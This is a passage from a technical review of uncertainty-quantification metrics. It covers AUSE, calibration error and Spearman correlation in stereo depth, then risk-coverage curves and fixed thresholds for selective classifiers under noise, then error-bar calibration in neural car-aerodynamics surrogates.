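Here R_score(α) is the mean absolute error after removing the share α of predictions with the highest scores, R_oracle(α) is the mean absolute error after removing the share α with the largest errors, and R is the mean absolute error of all predictions. For the five predictions in the first section, the gaps between R_score and R_oracle at the five coverage levels are 0, 0.5, 0, 0.75 and 0. Dividing their average, 0.25, by the mean error of 6.4 gives an AUSE of 0.039. A score that matches the oracle has an AUSE of zero.

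Calibration error for regression compares predicted percentiles with observed frequencies:

CE = Σ w_j (p_j − p̂_j)²

where p̂_j is the share of true values that fall below the predicted percentile p_j, and w_j is a weight. If only 70% of true values fall below their predicted 90th percentiles, that threshold contributes 0.04 times its weight.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL), which appeared earlier as a training loss, is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability density the model gave to the true value. It is lowest on average when the predicted distribution is the true one, but it also depends on how hard the task is. For a Gaussian prediction with the right standard deviation σ, the expected NLL is log σ + 1.42, so it rises with the errors even if the uncertainty is correct.

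### The results

The fifth column below is the AUSE multiplied by the mean error, which undoes the division in the formula.

| Noise level | Mean error (pixels) | Off by more than 1 pixel | AUSE | Gap to oracle (pixels) | Calibration error | NLL × 1,000 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 9.4% | 0.159 | 0.16 | 0.266 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 11.0% | 0.161 | 0.18 | 0.263 | 0.59 | 0.001 |
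| 0.2 | 1.85 | 15.9% | 0.128 | 0.24 | 0.246 | 0.74 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 2.81 | 22.5% | 0.113 | 0.32 | 0.221 | 0.90 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 4.01 | 29.8% | 0.103 | 0.41 | 0.195 | 1.06 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 37.3% | 0.099 | 0.54 | 0.169 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

The mean error, which stereo researchers call the end-point error, is the absolute difference between predicted and true disparity, averaged over all pixels and images. Xiong and colleagues take the falling AUSE and calibration error as evidence that the network can quantify its uncertainty under noise. They attribute the rising NLL to predictions becoming less sharp, meaning more spread out.

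### Why AUSE falls

Measured in pixels, the gap between the score and the oracle more than tripled, from 0.16 to 0.54. AUSE fell because it is divided by the mean error, which grew even faster. A robot that discards its least certain pixels therefore loses more accuracy to imperfect ranking at the highest noise level than on clean images, even though its AUSE is more than a third lower.

Dividing AUSE by the end-point error is useful when comparing models. *Probabilistic Modeling of Disparity Uncertainty for Robust and Efficient Stereo Matching* (2024) also does this, "to eliminate the factor of prediction accuracy". Without the division, an accurate model with a poor uncertainty score could get a better AUSE than an inaccurate model with a good one. In a noise sweep, though, much of the effect of noise is a loss of accuracy, and the divided AUSE alone does not show it.

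Did the ranking improve relative to what was possible? AUSE alone can't answer this, because the value for a random score also changes with noise. On clean images, a few pixels account for most of the error, so the oracle can remove nearly all of it by discarding them. As more pixels go wrong, the oracle's advantage over a random score shrinks. For a rough estimate, suppose that all of the error is shared equally among the pixels that are off by more than one pixel. If these make up a share q of all pixels, a random score has an AUSE of

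−((1 − q)/q) × ln(1 − q).

This is 0.95 on clean images and 0.78 at the highest noise level. The network's AUSE is about a sixth of the random value on clean images and about an eighth at the highest noise level. The ranking therefore probably improved in relative terms, but by less than the AUSE figures suggest.

### Why the calibration error falls

Noise can improve calibration if the predicted distributions were already too wide. Suppose a model predicts a standard deviation of 4 pixels, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The calibration error, averaged over evenly spaced percentiles, is 0.038. If noise raises the standard deviation of the errors to 4 pixels and the predicted distributions don't change, the calibration error falls to zero.

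The network's training makes this explanation plausible. Before comparing the predicted probabilities with the truth, the loss in *Hinge-Wasserstein* subtracts a margin from each bin, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. The sweep used a margin of 0.005, so the network can put just under that much probability on each of the 95 wrong disparity bins, or up to 47% in total, without any penalty.

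But excess width cannot fully explain the published calibration errors, because they are too large. If half of the true disparities lie on each side of the predicted medians, even infinitely wide distributions have an average squared gap of only 1/12, or 0.083. All six calibration errors in the sweep are at least twice that. Under equal weighting, most true disparities must therefore lie on the same side of the predicted median.

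This argument depends on the weights, which Xiong and colleagues do not specify. Their synthetic results are consistent with a plain average. On data with two separate branches, one of their models predicts a single wide Gaussian centred between the branches. A plain average gives a calibration error of about 0.02 here, and the published value is 0.0229. If the stereo test used other weights, the limit of 0.083 does not apply.

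The calibration error may also have fallen because of the bins. If the software uses the cumulative probability at the edge of a two-pixel bin, a confident and correct prediction puts the true disparity near the 0th or 100th percentile, which counts as bad calibration. Noise would then lower the calibration error just by spreading the probability over more bins. A plot of observed against predicted frequencies at each noise level would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper has no such plot for the stereo test. The fall in calibration error is therefore weak evidence that the network's uncertainty became more accurate.

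The rise in NLL is hard to interpret too. If the predictions were Gaussian with correct standard deviations at every noise level, errors 5.4 times as large would add about 1.7 to the NLL, so a rise alone does not mean the uncertainty got worse. The published values also seem to be on the wrong scale, so only the direction of the change is usable. In *Hinge-Wasserstein*, about 4% of clean pixels had errors of more than three pixels. The correct bin for such a pixel is not the most likely one, so its predicted probability is at most 0.5. These pixels alone would bring the average NLL to at least 0.028, more than 50 times the published 0.0005.

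### Checking the Spearman values

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing Spearman correlation with AUSE, mainly because of tests on synthetic data. They drew 1,000 test points from each of four simple formulas and scored the predictions of a deep ensemble and an energy-based model, which rates how well each possible output fits an input. They also computed each measure for the true distribution, the formula that generated the data.

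Because the formulas are public, it is possible to work out what AUSE and Spearman correlation should have been. Three cases are enough to show a problem:

- **Constant noise, true distribution.** Every point has the same standard deviation, so the score has no information about which errors are larger.
- **Varying noise, true distribution.** The standard deviation is 0.4 × |cos(1.5πx)|, where x is the input, and the score is exactly right.
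- **Two branches, ensemble.** The true values lie close to 0.5 + cos(2πx) or 0.5 − cos(2πx), with equal probability. The ensemble predicts about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about |cos(2πx)|, which is also nearly the size of the error.

| Data | AUSE, expected | AUSE, published | Spearman, expected | Spearman, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise, true distribution | 0.57 | 0.592 | 0 | 0.008 |
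| Varying noise, true distribution | 0.21 | 0.231 | 0.53 | 0.028 |
| Two branches, ensemble | below 0.01 | 0.007 | above 0.9 | −0.042 |

The expected value of 0.53 comes from the formula for a correct score, given in the section on molecules. The published AUSE values are all close to the expected ones, but the published Spearman values match only where the expected value is zero.

The AUSE and Spearman correlation reported for the two-branch method contradict each other, and this is clear without calculating the expected correlation. AUSE uses the scores only to rank the predictions. A value of 0.007 means that removing predictions by score lowers the error almost exactly as fast as removing them by true error, whereas a random score would have an AUSE of about 0.44 on these data. The two rankings must therefore be nearly the same, but the published Spearman correlation of −0.042 implies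 that they are unrelated.

All 12 published Spearman values on synthetic data lie between −0.042 and 0.044, with a typical size of 0.027. Two unrelated lists of 1,000 numbers would give a typical size of 0.032 by chance. The published values therefore look like chance correlations, as if the scores were no longer matched to their errors.

The stereo results contain a similar contradiction. At the highest noise level, 37% of pixels are off by more than one pixel. A score that perfectly separated these pixels from the rest would have a Spearman correlation of 0.70 if the order within both groups were random, and 0.40 even if the order within both were exactly reversed. The real score does not separate the groups perfectly, but an AUSE so far below the random value is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.004.

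Xiong and colleagues also argue that Spearman correlation varies too much between runs of the stereo test. The published variation is below 0.001 at the first five noise levels and 0.076 at the last, so this objection depends on one entry in the table.

### The explanation for the zeros

When Xiong and colleagues increased the size of the test set, the Spearman correlation approached zero. They attribute this to differences in error between points with nearly the same score, which they say weaken the correlation more when the points are dense. Such differences limit a correct score's correlation to 0.53 here. Adding points from the same formula only makes the estimate more precise, so it should settle near that value. But a correlation between unrelated lists shrinks towards zero as the lists get longer.

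The paper's first author, Kristoffersson Lind, repeats the conclusion in a doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation for Adaptable and Reliable Robotic Vision* (2026). The thesis says that Spearman correlation "fails completely", even for the true distribution, because small differences in score can cause large differences in rank when the data set is large. But the formula divides the squared rank differences by a term that grows with the size of the data set, so a shift of 1,000 places among a million predictions matters no more than a shift of one place among a thousand. AUSE sorts by the same scores, so if reordering nearly equal scores did cause serious trouble, AUSE would have the same problem.

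No corrected version seems to have appeared. In a 2025 conference poster, Xiong and colleagues repeat the claim that the correlation converges to zero, and the thesis reprints the paper with the same tables.

### What remains of the case for AUSE

AUSE is preferable to Spearman correlation for stereo depth because it takes the size of the errors into account, not because of the published Spearman values. On clean images, 91% of pixels are off by one pixel or less, and few users care whether an error is 0.1 or 0.2 pixels. Spearman correlation still counts the order of all these small errors. A score that ranked every pixel with an error above one pixel as most uncertain, but ordered the rest at random, would have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.26. Its AUSE could be close to zero, because little error would remain once those pixels were removed.

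When 37% of pixels are off by more than one pixel, the same kind of score would have a correlation of 0.70. Spearman correlation can therefore rise with noise just because more predictions fail, even if the score is no better at finding them. Neither measure can be compared across noise levels without a reference value for each level.

AUSE also has limitations, several of which Xiong and colleagues acknowledge. It has no fixed upper bound, and it does not reach zero when the uncertainty score is correct. On the constant-noise data, even the true distribution should get an AUSE of about 0.59, a value that looks poor. The simulated references that Pernot and Rasmussen and colleagues use for chemical data would help here too.

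AUSE can also differ a lot between models whose predictions look alike. In the fourth synthetic test, the training data had a gap that the test data filled. Both models made large errors in the gap, and Xiong and colleagues found the two models' predicted distributions visually similar, but the AUSE was 0.60 for the ensemble and 1.39 for the energy-based model. They ask whether this makes AUSE unstable, but the higher value may correctly reflect worse uncertainty scores from the energy-based model. An AUSE above 1 is possible only if removing the least certain predictions raises the average error at some coverage levels, so some of that model's largest errors must be among its more confident predictions.

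Spearman correlation is still useful as a second measure. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) notes that sparsification plots do not show how strongly uncertainty and error are related, and cites earlier work that used Spearman correlation to measure this. Reporting it alongside AUSE also helps catch calculation mistakes. If AUSE is close to zero and the errors vary smoothly in size, as on the two-branch data, a Spearman correlation near zero means that one of the two calculations is wrong.

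## Classifiers that may abstain and how to read their risk-coverage curves

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, unlike a stereo network's. Exact formulas therefore link several of the usual measures, so we can calculate how noise affects each one.

A selective classifier answers only if its confidence score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and the input goes to a person or a slower model. A risk-coverage curve shows the outcome at every possible threshold, though a deployed system uses only one.

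### Reading the curve

The right-hand end of the curve, at full coverage, is the classifier's error rate on all inputs. A useful score makes the curve fall towards the left from that point, while a useless score leaves it flat, because withholding predictions at random does not change the error rate of the rest.

Where the curve rises steeply, the predictions added as coverage increases are wrong much more often than those already kept. Two points on the curve are enough to calculate the error rate of the added predictions. Suppose the selective risk is 5% at 80% coverage and 8% at 90% coverage. Errors among the kept predictions then rise from 4% of the test set (0.8 × 0.05) to 7.2% (0.9 × 0.08). The added predictions make up 10% of the test set and the added errors 3.2%, so the error rate of the added predictions is 3.2 / 10 = 32%.

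The same arithmetic works on a single published point. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 that misclassified 708 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A threshold on entropy kept 84.8% of the images, and the error rate on those was 2.05%. The 1,518 withheld images must then have contained about 534 of the 708 errors, an error rate of 35%.

The left-hand end of a risk-coverage curve is unstable because few predictions remain there. At 1% coverage, a test set of 10,000 leaves 100 predictions. If their true error rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance of seeing no errors and a 14% chance of four or more. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) warns of convergence problems as coverage approaches zero. When the system abstains on every input, the selective risk is undefined, and Gogulapati rightly insists that it should not be recorded as zero.

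### Three areas

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels:

AURC = (1/N) Σ R_k

where R_k is the error rate among the k most confident predictions and N is the number of predictions. Lower is better.

Even the oracle has an AURC above zero. If the error rate is p, the oracle makes no errors until coverage reaches 1 − p, after which it has only wrong predictions left to add. For a large test set, its area is

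p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The excess AURC is the AURC minus this oracle value. The AUSE from the stereo experiment is the same quantity divided by the average error.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. If the most confident prediction is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and needs many right answers to come down. They replace selective risk with generalized risk, which is the share of *all* predictions that are both wrong and kept. The average of this over all coverage levels is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It has a simple formula:

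AUGRC = (1 − A)·acc·(1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2

where acc is the accuracy and A is the failure AUROC. The second term is the oracle's value, and the first is the extra cost of imperfect ranking. For a score that ranks at random, the two add up to half the error rate.

AUGRC is also half the probability that the more confident of two randomly drawn predictions is wrong. Traub and colleagues' description omits the half. Two scores from the same classifier have the same accuracy, so comparing them by AUGRC adds nothing to comparing them by failure AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) confirmed the formula on its own data to within 0.00001, so it did not use AUGRC as an independent check.

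An invented example shows how the areas can rank two systems differently. Each system makes 20 predictions, numbered from most to least confident. System X is wrong on predictions 1, 19 and 20, and system Y is wrong on predictions 9, 11, 13 and 15.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| AURC | 0.188 | 0.119 |
| Excess AURC | 0.172 | 0.093 |
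| AUGRC | 0.054 | 0.085 |

X is more accurate and ranks its errors better, yet Y scores better on both AURC and excess AURC. One error at the top of X's list accounts for 96% of X's AURC.

### How often the choice of area matters

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image data sets. When they switched from AURC to AUGRC, the top three changed on five of the six. To check whether the choice of test images explained this, they drew 500 bootstrap samples of each test set. The ranking was stable under each measure, so the disagreement comes from the measures.

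A comparison of two scores on CIFAR-10 resembles that of systems X and Y. The first score, DG-Res, comes from a classifier trained with an extra output for abstaining. The second, MCD-PE, is the entropy of the average prediction over many dropout passes. DG-Res had the higher accuracy and the better ranking, but MCD-PE had the better AURC. A handful of the 446 errors made with DG-Res caused this, four of them within the most confident 27% of predictions. Many of the most confident errors were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC was partly measuring faults in the test labels. In the full comparison, DG-Res moved from eighth under AURC to third under AUGRC, while MCD-PE dropped from fifth to seventh.

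The choice between the two measures mattered much less on corrupted images. In Traub and colleagues' rankings for corrupted CIFAR-10, averaged over five severities, all 13 scores have the same rank under both measures. In their corresponding rankings for CIFAR-100, the top six are the same and no score moves more than two places. This is probably because corruption produces thousands of errors, so a few confident ones no longer dominate the area. In a noise sweep, the two areas are therefore most likely to disagree at noise level zero.

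### The case for AURC

The user of a selective classifier sees only the answers it gives, and selective risk is the error rate of those answers. A system that answers only the tenth of cases it is most confident about must make few errors on them, so a measure that weights those errors heavily suits it. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk once the threshold is known, but they object to averaging it over all thresholds.

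Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out exactly how AURC weights each error. For a large test set the weight is

−ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. The weights average to one, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with some of the weight moved towards confident errors. Errors among the most confident 1% of predictions get 5.6 times the average weight. In AUGRC, they get about twice the average.

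Zhou and colleagues prove that AURC can be estimated from a finite test set even though its weight grows without limit. The usual estimate is slightly biased, but it converges to the true value at a rate of √(ln n / n) for n test examples, a little slower than the 1/√n of an ordinary average. Small test sets remain a problem because the estimated weights are least reliable for the most confident predictions, where each error also counts most.

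Because AURC is a weighted average of errors, it can also serve as a training loss. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned six network architectures on CIFAR-10 this way, and all six had a lower AURC than with the standard loss. A ResNet-18 had an AURC of 0.045 instead of 0.050. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better ranking and how much from higher accuracy. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) uses the same form of AURC to relate it to other weighted training losses, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the weights to language models.

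AUGRC is the better default for comparing methods, because improving either accuracy or ranking always improves it. AURC makes sense for a system that will run at low coverage, provided someone has checked the labels of its most confident errors. Both treat all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same curve and the same AURC while one makes much more serious mistakes. The same is true of AUGRC when predictions are scored only as right or wrong, because it also depends only on which predictions in the ranking are wrong.

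### What a noise sweep does when ranking stays constant

Noise lowers accuracy, and most of these measures change with accuracy even if the score is exactly as good at picking out errors as before. A short derivation gives the size of the effect for Spearman correlation. Let p be the error rate, and assume no two scores are equal.

1. Divide each prediction's uncertainty rank by the number of predictions, and call the result U. In a large test set, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12.
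2. All the right predictions tie for one error rank and all the wrong ones for another. Spearman correlation is therefore the ordinary correlation between U and a variable that is 1 for wrong predictions and 0 for right ones. The variance of that variable is p(1 − p).
3. The average U of the wrong predictions is the share of all predictions that have a lower uncertainty score than a typical wrong one. A wrong prediction outranks a share A of the right predictions and, on average, half of the wrong ones, which gives (1 − p)A + p/2.
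4. By the same reasoning, the average U of the right predictions is p(1 − A) + (1 − p)/2.
5. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves A − ½. The error rate has cancelled out.
6. The covariance is p(1 − p) times this difference. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

ρ = p(1 − p)(A − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/12) = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2A − 1)

The factor √(3p(1 − p)) depends only on the error rate p. It is also the highest correlation any untied score can reach, because 2A − 1 cannot exceed 1. This maximum is 0.38 at a 5% error rate and 0.87 at 50%.

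The table holds the failure AUROC at 0.85 and changes only the error rate. AURC also depends on where in the ranking the errors fall, so calculating its columns requires assuming that a threshold that keeps a share v of the correct predictions keeps a share v^5.67 of the wrong ones, which gives a failure AUROC of 0.85 at every error rate.

| Error rate | Spearman | AUGRC | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC |
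|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.033 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.163 | 0.225 | 0.071 | 0.21 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but reporting only Spearman correlation would make it look as if noise had more than doubled the quality of the score, while reporting only AUGRC would make the score look about 19 times worse. Spearman correlation also doesn't keep rising with the error rate. It would be back at 0.48 at an error rate of 80%.

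Subtracting the oracle's area doesn't solve the problem, because the excess AURC still grows eightfold. Normalized AURC, in the last column, comes closest. It divides the excess AURC by the excess that a random score would have. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* uses this metric and found that it got worse on ImageNet-C. The drop in accuracy explained the change, which had at first looked like a loss of robustness. The small rise in the table shows how a drop in accuracy can have this effect.

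The same caution applies to published results under noise. In the benchmark by Traub and colleagues, the top softmax probability had an AUGRC of 0.005 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.068 on corrupted ones. Lower accuracy could explain much of that difference. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) found selective classification harder under noise than under blur, weather or digital corruption, whichever score it used. It measured this with AURC, so the finding may only show that noise caused more errors. Reporting accuracy and failure AUROC separately at each noise level avoids this ambiguity.

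### Where the gap to the oracle comes from

At any coverage, the gap to the oracle is the oracle's selective accuracy minus the system's. Averaged over all coverage levels, it equals the excess AURC. Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot, in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set out to explain the gap by bounding it with a sum of five terms:

- **Ambiguous labels:** the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the inputs kept.
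- **A weak classifier:** how far the actual classifier falls short of the best possible one on those inputs.
- **Poor ranking:** the accuracy lost because the score keeps inputs other than those most likely to be right.
- **A finite test set:** random variation, which shrinks as the test set grows.
- **Other causes:** mainly incomplete training and a change in the data, such as noise.

Their experiments support the first two as causes. The curves moved further from the oracle with smaller networks and got worse on images whose labels human annotators disagreed about. The five terms are useful as a checklist.

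The mathematics is less convincing. The printed formula for a weak classifier compares the probability that the classifier is right with the probability that the label is class 1, so a perfect classifier would get the largest possible penalty on an unambiguous input of class 0. The surrounding text suggests that the second probability should be the accuracy of the best possible classifier. But with that correction, the first two terms add up to the entire selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The bound then holds without the ranking term, and the five terms cannot be shares of the gap.

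The gap to the oracle divides exactly into only two parts, the gap that would remain if the score were the true probability of being right and the ranking term. Suppose a classifier has a 95% chance of being right on half of its inputs and a 65% chance on the rest. At 50% coverage, the oracle's accuracy is 100%, because 80% of all answers are right, which is more than enough to fill the covered half. A score equal to the true probabilities would get 95%. If the actual score gets 90%, then 5 points of the 10-point gap are due to chance and 5 to poor ranking. The part due to chance corresponds to the shortfall of a correct score on the molecular data.

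Rabanser and Papernot also found that the gap widened as CIFAR-10 images became more severely corrupted. They take this to mean that abstaining no longer isolates the easy inputs. But the gap can widen eightfold with no change in failure AUROC, as the excess AURC column above shows, so a wider gap is weak evidence of worse ranking.

### Thresholds chosen on clean data

Redrawing the risk-coverage curve at each noise level assumes a new threshold each time, but a deployed system keeps the threshold its engineers chose on clean data.

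Suppose two systems have identical risk-coverage curves on clean images and identical curves on noisy ones. Each classifies 1,000 images, shown in the table in five equal groups by confidence.

| Confidence group | Wrong, clean images | Wrong, noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 200 | 0 | 10 |
| Next 200 | 2 | 20 |
| Next 200 | 4 | 40 |
| Next 200 | 14 | 80 |
| Lowest 200 | 80 | 150 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 300 |

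The engineers choose a threshold that keeps 80% of the clean images, which gives a selective risk of 20/800 = 2.5%. In the first system, uncertainty scores rise so much under noise that only the most confident group still passes. In the second, the noisy images get the same spread of scores as the clean ones.

| | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, either system | 80% | 2.5% | 20 |
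| Noisy images, threshold reset to keep 80% | 80% | 18.8% | 150 |
| Noisy images, clean threshold, scores rise | 20% | 5.0% | 10 |
| Noisy images, clean threshold, scores do not rise | 80% | 18.8% | 150 |

On noisy images, the second system gives 15 times as many wrong answers as the first. Yet the two systems have the same failure AUROC and score the same on every measure computed from the noisy curve.

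The systems also differ in how easily an operator would notice the trouble. An operator can measure coverage without labels by counting abstentions, but measuring selective risk requires the correct answers. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses coverage as an alarm. It computes limits within which coverage should stay on familiar data and treats a violation as a sign that the data have changed. This alarm would go off for the first system but not for the second, where it is needed more.

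Engineers can attach a statistical guarantee to a threshold, but it holds only for data like those used to choose the threshold. Gogulapati's procedure fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance, counts the errors each one lets through on a labelled calibration set, and computes an upper confidence limit for each error rate. Among the thresholds whose limit is below the target, it picks the one that accepts the most images. The limits must hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size at once, so a threshold has to accept at least 171 images without an error before its limit drops below 5%, compared with 59 if it were tested alone. With 250 calibration images, a score based on distances between the network's internal features could not meet the 5% target.

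The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the calibration images. Gogulapati says the guarantee does not extend to arbitrary shifts, and tested only clean images.

### What happens to fixed thresholds in practice

Results on ImageNet-C include examples of both invented systems. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) studies conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes meant to include the true one with a chosen probability. An empty set amounts to abstaining. With thresholds set on clean images, 6% of the sets were empty under mild brightness changes and 76% under the strongest loss of contrast, so in the second case the system mostly abstained. Under the strongest elastic distortion, only 16% of the sets were empty, but just 32% of the others contained the true class, so the system usually answered and most of its answers were wrong.

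Scores often respond to a change in the data, but not enough. The 2024 paper *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* set thresholds to keep 70% of familiar images. It then applied them to images from outside the training classes, where the ideal coverage is zero. For classifiers trained on handwritten digits or house numbers, 11 of 16 methods kept less than 1%. For those trained on CIFAR-10, even the strictest method, an ensemble, kept 5.7%.

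Models that combine several kinds of input show the same weakness. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupted some of the inputs, such as the picture or the sound, and recorded the models' confidence. With two inputs corrupted, average accuracy fell to about 61%, while every model's average confidence stayed at 78% or more. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, six of the eight had confidence close to 100% at every level of corruption, so no fixed threshold could have worked well on those six.

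The largest recent test of certified thresholds, *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), used language models that choose from a list of options. It certified thresholds for a maximum error rate of 10% and then changed the data, for example by introducing new topics or rewording the options. With a score learned from several signals, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. With the top probability, it exceeded 10% in 5 to 15, even though those thresholds were certified the same way. The quality of the score therefore mattered as well as the procedure for choosing the threshold.

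Making an uncertainty score respond more strongly to unfamiliar data does not always improve it. Saeed and colleagues first included the distance from familiar data in their score. The score learned that predictions on distant inputs are usually wrong, which failed on easy inputs that looked unfamiliar and on hard ones that looked familiar. They then removed distance from the score and used it only to choose between thresholds, which made little difference to the results.

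Some fixed abstention rules do carry over to new data. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) calibrated three image-and-text models on ordinary photographs and tested them on sketches. The models answered only when the conformal set had five classes or fewer, which kept 47% to 74% of the sketches. The true class was in 88% to 90% of those sets, against a target of 90%. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved thresholds from one collection of factual writing tasks to another and found error rates broadly in line with the targets. Both changes were milder than heavy noise, because people can still recognise a sketch and the two collections of writing tasks are closely related.

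A classifier can also achieve a low error rate by hardly ever answering. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore certify a minimum coverage along with a maximum risk, and refuse to certify if they cannot establish both. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method never issued a false certificate. It issued 583 certificates when it was given the exact change in the data, but only 8 when it had to estimate the change. It also refused to certify in a test on real data, where the questions changed from ones about Wikipedia articles to ones about news stories.

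Their theory would be hard to apply to a noise sweep because it requires a limit on how much more common any kind of input becomes after the change. Very grainy images hardly ever occur in a clean data set, so under strong noise there is no useful limit. The practical alternative is to measure how a fixed threshold performs at each noise level.

*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) has a suitable design for this. It adds increasing Gaussian noise to medical images in 13 steps, ending with a completely black image, and records the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each step. In the invented example, the shares on noisy images would be 19%, 1% and 80% for the first system and 65%, 15% and 20% for the second.

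## Car aerodynamics, where ranking is good and interval widths are wrong

To decide when to abstain, an engineer needs only a threshold on the uncertainty score, whatever its units, but an error bar must also be the right size. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) measured both the ranking of errors and the size of the error bars on the same predictions. Two of its three methods ranked errors well but gave standard deviations that were too small by a factor of three or four.

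Full simulations of the airflow around a car take a lot of computing, so engineers train neural networks, called surrogates, to approximate the results. The network receives a mesh of points on the car's surface. At each point it predicts the pressure and the three components of wall shear stress, which is the friction of the air along the surface. Tangsali and colleagues trained it on 3,252 fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes to the tail without a step, and tested it on 100 others. They also tested it on 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estate cars, two body styles that were not in the training data.

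They compared three uncertainty methods:

- **Dropout:** the spread of 20 dropout passes, with a dropout rate learned for each layer.
- **Deep ensemble:** the spread of five networks.
- **Gaussian process:** a final layer whose variance has two parts. One is meant to grow as the network's internal features move away from those of the training examples. The other comes from a small network that learns the typical size of the remaining errors.

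The results for fastbacks were:

| Method | Spearman correlation | Root mean square of error/σ | True values inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.726 | 1.25 | 90.0% |
| Dropout | 0.561 | 4.27 | 51.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.549 | 3.05 | 68.1% |

Tangsali and colleagues computed each correlation among the points of one car, separately for pressure and each shear component, then averaged the results. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across the three body styles. These are high, since a correct score reaches only 0.61 when the true standard deviations are spread evenly from zero and the errors are normally distributed. The typical error therefore probably varies very unevenly across a car.

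The third column should be 1, but with dropout the errors were more than four times as large as the predicted standard deviations, and nearly half of the true values fell outside intervals that should have contained 95% of them. Unlike the body-landmark network, these networks lost no accuracy by producing uncertainty scores. The dropout network's relative pressure error was 0.205, compared with 0.231 for the plain network.

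The dropout network and the ensemble gave intervals of the wrong width because their training doesn't tie the spread of their outputs to the size of their errors. The Gaussian process has a component trained to match the size of the errors. Its nearly correct width came mainly from this component, since its distance-based part contributed a standard deviation only about a tenth as large as the total.

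Some of the difference in ranking may come from the small number of samples. On one airfoil in a second data set, the correlation between dropout's spread and the error rose from 0.570 with five passes to 0.658 with 40. An ensemble of five gives a similarly noisy estimate of spread.

### Repairing the width without changing the order

Tangsali and colleagues corrected the widths with a multiplier, which is the square root of the constant that Ledda and colleagues used for dropout variances. They fitted one multiplier for pressure and one for each shear component, using 100 fastbacks reserved for the fit. For dropout, the multipliers ranged from 3.62 to 5.01. On the test fastbacks, dropout's error ratio fell from 4.27 to 0.999 and the share of true values inside its 95% interval rose from 51.1% to 94.8%, while the correlation stayed at 0.561.

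Spearman correlation and the risk-coverage curve depend only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score σ with f(σ), where f is any strictly increasing function, therefore leaves them unchanged, along with AUSE, AURC and the failure AUROC. A Spearman correlation of 0.561 is compatible with standard deviations that are correct, four times too small or a thousand times too large.

The argument holds only if f is strictly increasing and the same for every prediction. Separate multipliers for pressure and shear preserve the order within each, but could change the order of a list that pools both. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, fits a step function that is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing. Predictions on the same step become tied, which can shift the correlation slightly.

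Temperature scaling of a classifier can also break the rule, because the new top probability depends on all the class probabilities. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. Image A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has one of 0.40 and three of 0.20, so A has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 0.3, A's top probability rises to 0.59 but B's rises to 0.77, because A's second class is almost as probable as its first, while B's other classes are each half as probable as its top class. For this reason, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports AURC both before and after temperature scaling.

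### Right on average and wrong in places

A single multiplier can correct only the average interval width. In the following invented example, errors are normally distributed, and half the points lie on smooth panels and half along the rear edge of the roof.

| | Smooth panels | Rear edge | All points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error/σ before correction | 2.0 | 5.7 | 4.27 |
| Error/σ after multiplying σ by 4.27 | 0.47 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
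| Inside the 95% interval before | 67% | 27% | 47% |
| Inside the 95% interval after | 100% | 86% | 93% |

After correction, the intervals on the panels are more than twice as wide as they should be and those at the edge are too narrow, even though the overall figures look good. Fixing this requires a different multiplier for each region, which can change the order of the scores and so may improve the ranking too.

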